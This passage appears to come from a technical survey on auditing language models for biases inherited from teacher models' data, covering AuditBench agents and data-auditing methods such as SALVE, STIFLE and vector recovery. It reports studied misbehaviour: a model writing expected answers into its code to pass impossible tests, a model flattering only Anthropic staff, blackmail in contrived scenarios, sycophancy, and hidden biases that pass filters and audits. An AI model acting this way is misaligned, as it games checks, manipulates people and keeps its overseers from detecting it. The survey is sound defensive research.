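Auditors can use the word lists and descriptions from these methods to choose what to ask the model. In one AuditBench case, a model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. When it also had a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent used internal tools to guess that another model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by prompting it.

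Auditing agents can miss a behaviour even when a tool gives them a relevant clue. One model in AuditBench passed impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

A lead usually fits several biases, so the auditor needs questions that separate them. Suppose ADL returns "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The student may prefer cats, dislike them, or merely use the words more often. Questions about favourite and least favourite animals would separate the first two. Prompts where no animal makes sense would test the third, and requests for short stories would show whether the bias appears when the student isn't asked about animals.

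The auditor should put these questions to a control student as well as to the base model, and should use different prompts from those that produced the lead. Otherwise a chance pattern in the first set would count twice. If the control names the cat 2% of the time and the student 10%, the usual formula gives about 135 questions per model. If the auditor tests 20 leads and divides the 5% false-alarm rate among them, each lead needs about 255 questions per model. Testing all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary with the same correction would take about 560 per model for each token. The stricter threshold therefore requires only moderately more questions per token, and the main benefit of a lead is that the auditor knows which questions to write.

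The condition that triggers a bias is harder to find than the bias itself. Diff Interpretation Tuning never recovered a trigger, and the introspection adapter reported lost refusals without mentioning the cipher. Behavioural tools sometimes do better. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. No internal tool helped with this behaviour.

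If a targeted test finds no difference from the control, the lead may have been false. The auditor should repeat the internal measurement on a control student and steer along the lead before reporting an unexpressed bias. If the lead passes both checks, the auditor can report an internal difference and the largest shift in answers that the test could have missed.

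## Auditing the training data and the teacher

A developer can also audit the student's training data and the teacher that generated it. These audits do not depend on the student's answers, so a developer can run them before training or after a behavioural audit has found nothing. They show which biases the student could have inherited, but the developer can only confirm that it inherited them by testing the student.

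### Reading the data

The simplest way to audit a dataset is to read it, but reading the number lists of Cloud and colleagues revealed nothing. When they put hundreds or thousands of the examples into a model's prompt, the model could not name the trait either.

Hadley and Gultepe tested the explanation that the pattern in the numbers has no meaning a reader could find. A teacher that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and an auditor could notice that. Or the preference might shift the numbers through accidental connections in the teacher's weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This favours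 accidental connections, though they tried only one version of the test and do not treat it as proof.

An auditor can also examine how the base model processes the data. Hadley and Gultepe ran it on 512 lists from each steered teacher and 512 from an unbiased one. The difference in average activations was unrelated to the teacher's steering vector. However, the gradients of the loss, which show how the activations would have to change to predict the numbers better, aligned with the vector, clearly in Gemma and weakly in Llama. For prompted teachers, neither activations nor gradients showed anything related to the animal. Even for steered teachers, the audit worked only because the researchers already had the right vectors to compare with, since the gradients alone did not translate into animal words.

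Data attribution traces a behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on a training token z, and g(q) the gradient of the loss on the answer "dog" to a question about favourite animals. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on z also makes "dog" more likely. A common score is g(z)ᵀH⁻¹g(q), where H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the loss is to weight changes in each direction.

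Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested such scores on three models with three animals each. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top-scoring 10% of tokens for "dog" transferred the preference as strongly as the whole dataset. For "elephant", the scores separated influential tokens from the rest much less well. Scores for whole lists were close to useless in OLMo-3-7B, except for dogs. Divergence tokens usually gave a better signal, but finding them takes extra teachers with other known biases. Attribution needs no extra teachers, but it only works for a behaviour that someone already suspects. It can therefore help a developer clean a dataset after an audit has found a bias.

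### Recovering the teacher's prompt

When a teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, an auditor can try to reconstruct the prompt from the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show why this should be possible. Suppose the teacher wrote its replies under the prompt s*, and the auditor gives the base model a prompt s and measures its average loss on those replies. With unlimited, unfiltered data,

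loss(s) = entropy of the teacher's replies + KL(replies under s* ‖ replies under s)

The entropy does not depend on s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when s = s* and positive otherwise, because two different prompts almost never give a model exactly the same probabilities. The teacher's own prompt therefore predicts the data better than any other. In practice the data is finite and filtered, and no one can try every prompt, so Hu and colleagues use a three-step method, SALVE, to search for a prompt similar in meaning to the teacher's.

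1. The auditor freezes the base model and trains a soft prompt, a sequence of 128 vectors that takes the place of the system prompt, to predict the dataset as well as possible.
2. With the soft prompt in place, the auditor asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. The model often replies with something generic, so the auditor builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round the model proposes 64 continuations, and the auditor keeps the four that best predict a sample of the data.

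Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on each of four sets of number lists, which came from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". As system prompts, these texts made Qwen name the animal 88% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the original prompts and 5% for Qwen's default prompt. When another language model proposed prompts after seeing examples and scores, none named the animal. Token-by-token searches found gibberish prompts that predicted the numbers better than the default prompt did, but these also named no animal.

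SALVE needs the base model's weights and the dataset, but not a list of suspected traits or a control teacher. Hu and colleagues also tried it on data from steered teachers, where it was much less reliable. In about a third of those runs, the search rejected a candidate prompt that named the animal, often because a generic prompt fitted the numbers better. A single prompt can describe only a dataset's strongest effects, so it could easily miss a small bias in a large and varied dataset.

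### A trait in the data that the student does not show

Hu and colleagues found that SALVE can recover a trait from data that barely changes the student's behaviour. Students based on two Llama 3 models hardly changed their favourite animals after training on their teachers' numbers, yet the recovered prompts still named the teachers' favourites. A behavioural audit can therefore correctly clear a student even when a data audit correctly flags its dataset.

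The discrepancy matters because a different training method can bring the trait out. Hu and colleagues appended 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing. In a separate experiment, they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector. Either change made Llama students acquire the preference from the same data. A developer who clears one student and then reuses its dataset with a new training method could therefore get a biased student.

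This does not show that the original Llama students carried the preference internally, because SALVE examines the data, not the student. Likewise, recovering a letter preference from the data that Phi-3-medium's student trained on would show only that the data contained a signal the student could have learned.

A data audit is not always more sensitive than a behavioural one. When Hu and colleagues replaced part of the biased data with unbiased numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same dilution at which the students began to prefer it. For a diluted dataset, SALVE's main advantage over asking the students a few questions about animals would have been that the auditor didn't need to know which questions to ask.

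### Recovering a steering vector

Morgulis and Hewitt recovered a vector instead of a prompt. They froze the base model and used 10,000 of the steered teacher's lists to train one vector, along with its strength and the range of layers where it applies. They then added the vector to the model at increasing strengths while it answered 20 short, neutral questions such as "Who are you?". Finally, they asked GPT-4o to guess from the replies what the vector meant.

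Across four models, the recovered vectors had a high cosine similarity with the teachers' vectors and were usually close enough to identify the bias. The same procedure gave scores near zero on numbers from unsteered teachers. It also worked for whole sentences, though less well than for animals. When the teacher's vector encoded the false claim that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple, the recovered vector made Qwen repeat that claim. Students trained on such data still gave the target sentences a low probability, so a behavioural audit that looked for those sentences in ordinary answers would probably have found nothing.

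The method assumes that the teacher's bias was one vector added equally across neighbouring layers. In preliminary tests it failed on data from prompted teachers, the kind of data on which SALVE works best. An auditor who does not know how the teacher got its bias would have to try both methods.

### Finding what several datasets share

Egan and colleagues recover an unknown trait from several datasets by the same teacher. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that the teacher's trait affects all of its datasets in much the same way, while the skills that each dataset teaches vary. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in weights. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated trait direction is

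û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

This roughly divides each direction's average by its variance. Suppose a trait contributes 1 to every change on average, with a variance of 0.01, and coding ability contributes 10, with a variance of 25. The trait scores 100 and coding ability 0.4, although coding ability accounts for more of the average change.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten kinds of data, including number lists, lists of minerals, code and news summaries. For each test they computed the direction from nine students and applied it to the tenth. To see what the direction represented, they subtracted the student's component along it several times over, which reverses the component instead of just removing it. At five to eight times the component, the student named the teacher's animal even in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. It also named the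 animal when asked for its least favourite, so the test revealed the animal but not the teacher's attitude towards it.

STIFLE returns a direction for any collection of datasets, whether or not the teacher has a trait, and a harmless stylistic habit that the teacher shows everywhere could produce one. Egan and colleagues therefore call it a screening procedure and leave the auditor to interpret the result. They also argue that a trait the method misses because it varies between datasets poses little threat, since students would not inherit it reliably. This argument is less convincing for conditional behaviour, which they leave to future work, because such behaviour can be harmful even if it appears only on rare prompts.

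### Biases that cross between model families

Ordinary prose can carry a bias towards a subject such as Catholicism from one model family to another, and it gives an auditor more to find than numbers do. But when Draganov and colleagues removed explicit references to the subject from concise answers, they found no filter or detector that reliably caught the bias, even when the defender knew what it was.

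Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for the bias in the dataset as a whole instead of in single replies. They converted each reply into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average embedding of unbiased models' replies to the same prompt. They averaged the differences over the dataset and listed the 20 terms closest to the result in a vocabulary of 780. They counted a bias as detected if any of the 20 was related to it.

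When the unbiased replies came from the teacher's own model, the method detected 97% of biases and wrongly matched 7% of the others. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance, was 0.83. When the auditor did not know the teacher and used unbiased replies from two other models, the method detected 57% and wrongly matched 11%, and the coefficient fell to 0.46. The source of the unbiased replies matters because each teacher expresses a bias in its own vocabulary. GPT-4.1's dataset about the United Kingdom was close to "telly" and "bloke", while Gemma's was close to "Antiques" and "Literary".

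The method usually identifies a general subject, but it confuses Ronald Reagan with Stalin and New York with the United Kingdom. It may not distinguish datasets that argue for a subject from those that argue against it. Jürß and Liò used datasets in which every reply came from a biased teacher, so the method's performance on mixed data is unknown.

| Method | What it recovers | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
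|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient comparison (Hadley and Gultepe) | a match with a known vector | base model's weights and candidate vectors | fails for prompted teachers |
| Data attribution (Weckbecker and colleagues) | tokens that cause a behaviour | biased model's weights and the suspected behaviour | inconsistent across models and animals |
| SALVE (Hu and colleagues) | a prompt that describes the trait | base model's weights | weaker for steered teachers |
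| Vector recovery (Morgulis and Hewitt) | the teacher's vector and a description | base model's weights and a steered teacher | fails for prompted teachers |
| STIFLE (Egan and colleagues) | a direction in the weights | base model's weights and several datasets from one teacher | returns a direction even without a trait |
| Embedding signature (Jürß and Liò) | words related to the subject | unbiased replies to the same prompts | finds the subject, not the attitude |

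### Checking the teacher

An auditor who cannot find a trait in the data can test the model that wrote the data. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026 by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports how much a teacher's replies affect three traits of Gemini: doubt that the current year is really 2026, negative emotion when a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, and blackmail in a contrived scenario that offers the opportunity. The paper studies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example replies. It reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later training.

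The team took 10,000 prompts from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model that lacks these traits, and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different models' replies to them. The student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when it was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies, but these traits largely disappeared when it was trained on OLMo's original training replies. The scores of students trained on replies by Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also tended to follow their teachers' scores. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's own to OLMo's, and the choice of teacher made little further difference.

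Filtering did not remove the traits. The team picked out 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date and 540 where a reply involved role-play. Deleting the date prompts barely reduced the doubt about dates, and deleting the role-play prompts barely reduced the blackmail. But replacing only Gemini's replies to those prompts with OLMo's removed the corresponding trait. The team's explanation is that after deletion the student can still learn the trait from related behaviour in the remaining replies, whereas a replacement shows it what to do instead.

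A follow-up on openly available models found the same pattern, with teachers and students from different families.

| Trait | Teacher → student | Student before training | After deleting suspect examples | After adding or substituting another model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 → Nemotron 3 | 5% | 26% | 9% |
| Denying documented facts on subjects sensitive in China | Qwen3.5 → Llama 3.2 | 1% | about 35% | about 5% |

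In the blackmail experiment, deleting 844 role-play prompts out of 20,000 left the rate unchanged at 26%. In the censorship experiment, a classifier found only four replies on sensitive subjects among 20,000, so the student must have learned the denials from replies about other things. The 5% figure came from adding 660 prompts on those subjects with an honest model's answers. However, when Qwen3.5 replaced Nemotron as the student, it learned almost no blackmail from the same teacher.

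Subliminal learning probably doesn't fully explain these results, because it transfers weakly between different base models. The Google DeepMind team counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning in Gemini, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Some replies may contain mild versions of a trait that the filters miss. Either way, a dataset can pass an auditor's search for the trait and still transmit it.

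An auditor can test the teacher to learn which traits to look for in the student, and one test can serve every student of that teacher. But this test is also a behavioural audit, so it can miss a trait that its prompts do not bring out. A student can also show a trait more often than its teacher. In the Gemini study, students doubted the date less often than their teachers but committed blackmail more often.

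### What a record of origin leaves out

A developer can record which model wrote each training example and under which system prompt. If a teacher later proves biased, an auditor can use this record to find every student trained on its outputs. The record does not rule out bias that comes from data selection.

Hu and colleagues studied one such case using Logit-Linear Selection. From 740,000 existing pairs of preferred and rejected replies, they kept the 25,000 that agreed most with a prompt for sycophancy or for harmful behaviour. The selected pairs looked unrelated to the prompt, but models trained on them, including models from other families, became more sycophantic or more misaligned.

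SALVE recovered a revealing prompt in at least one of three attempts for almost all models. It nearly always returned generic prompts on randomly chosen pairs, which is some evidence that it seldom raises false alarms. It still missed some cases. For example, one Qwen run on the sycophancy data recovered only an instruction to be friendly and playful. Some recovered prompts also contained invented details, such as a strong opinion about carbohydrates.

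The random numbers that Long and Paulo used are a harder case, because a provenance record would correctly show that no teacher generated them. The bias came only from the choice of which numbers counted in training. In this preliminary work from November 2026, the choices that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different starting weights. To detect the bias before testing the student, an auditor would also need the training code and the rule that decided which parts of the data counted.
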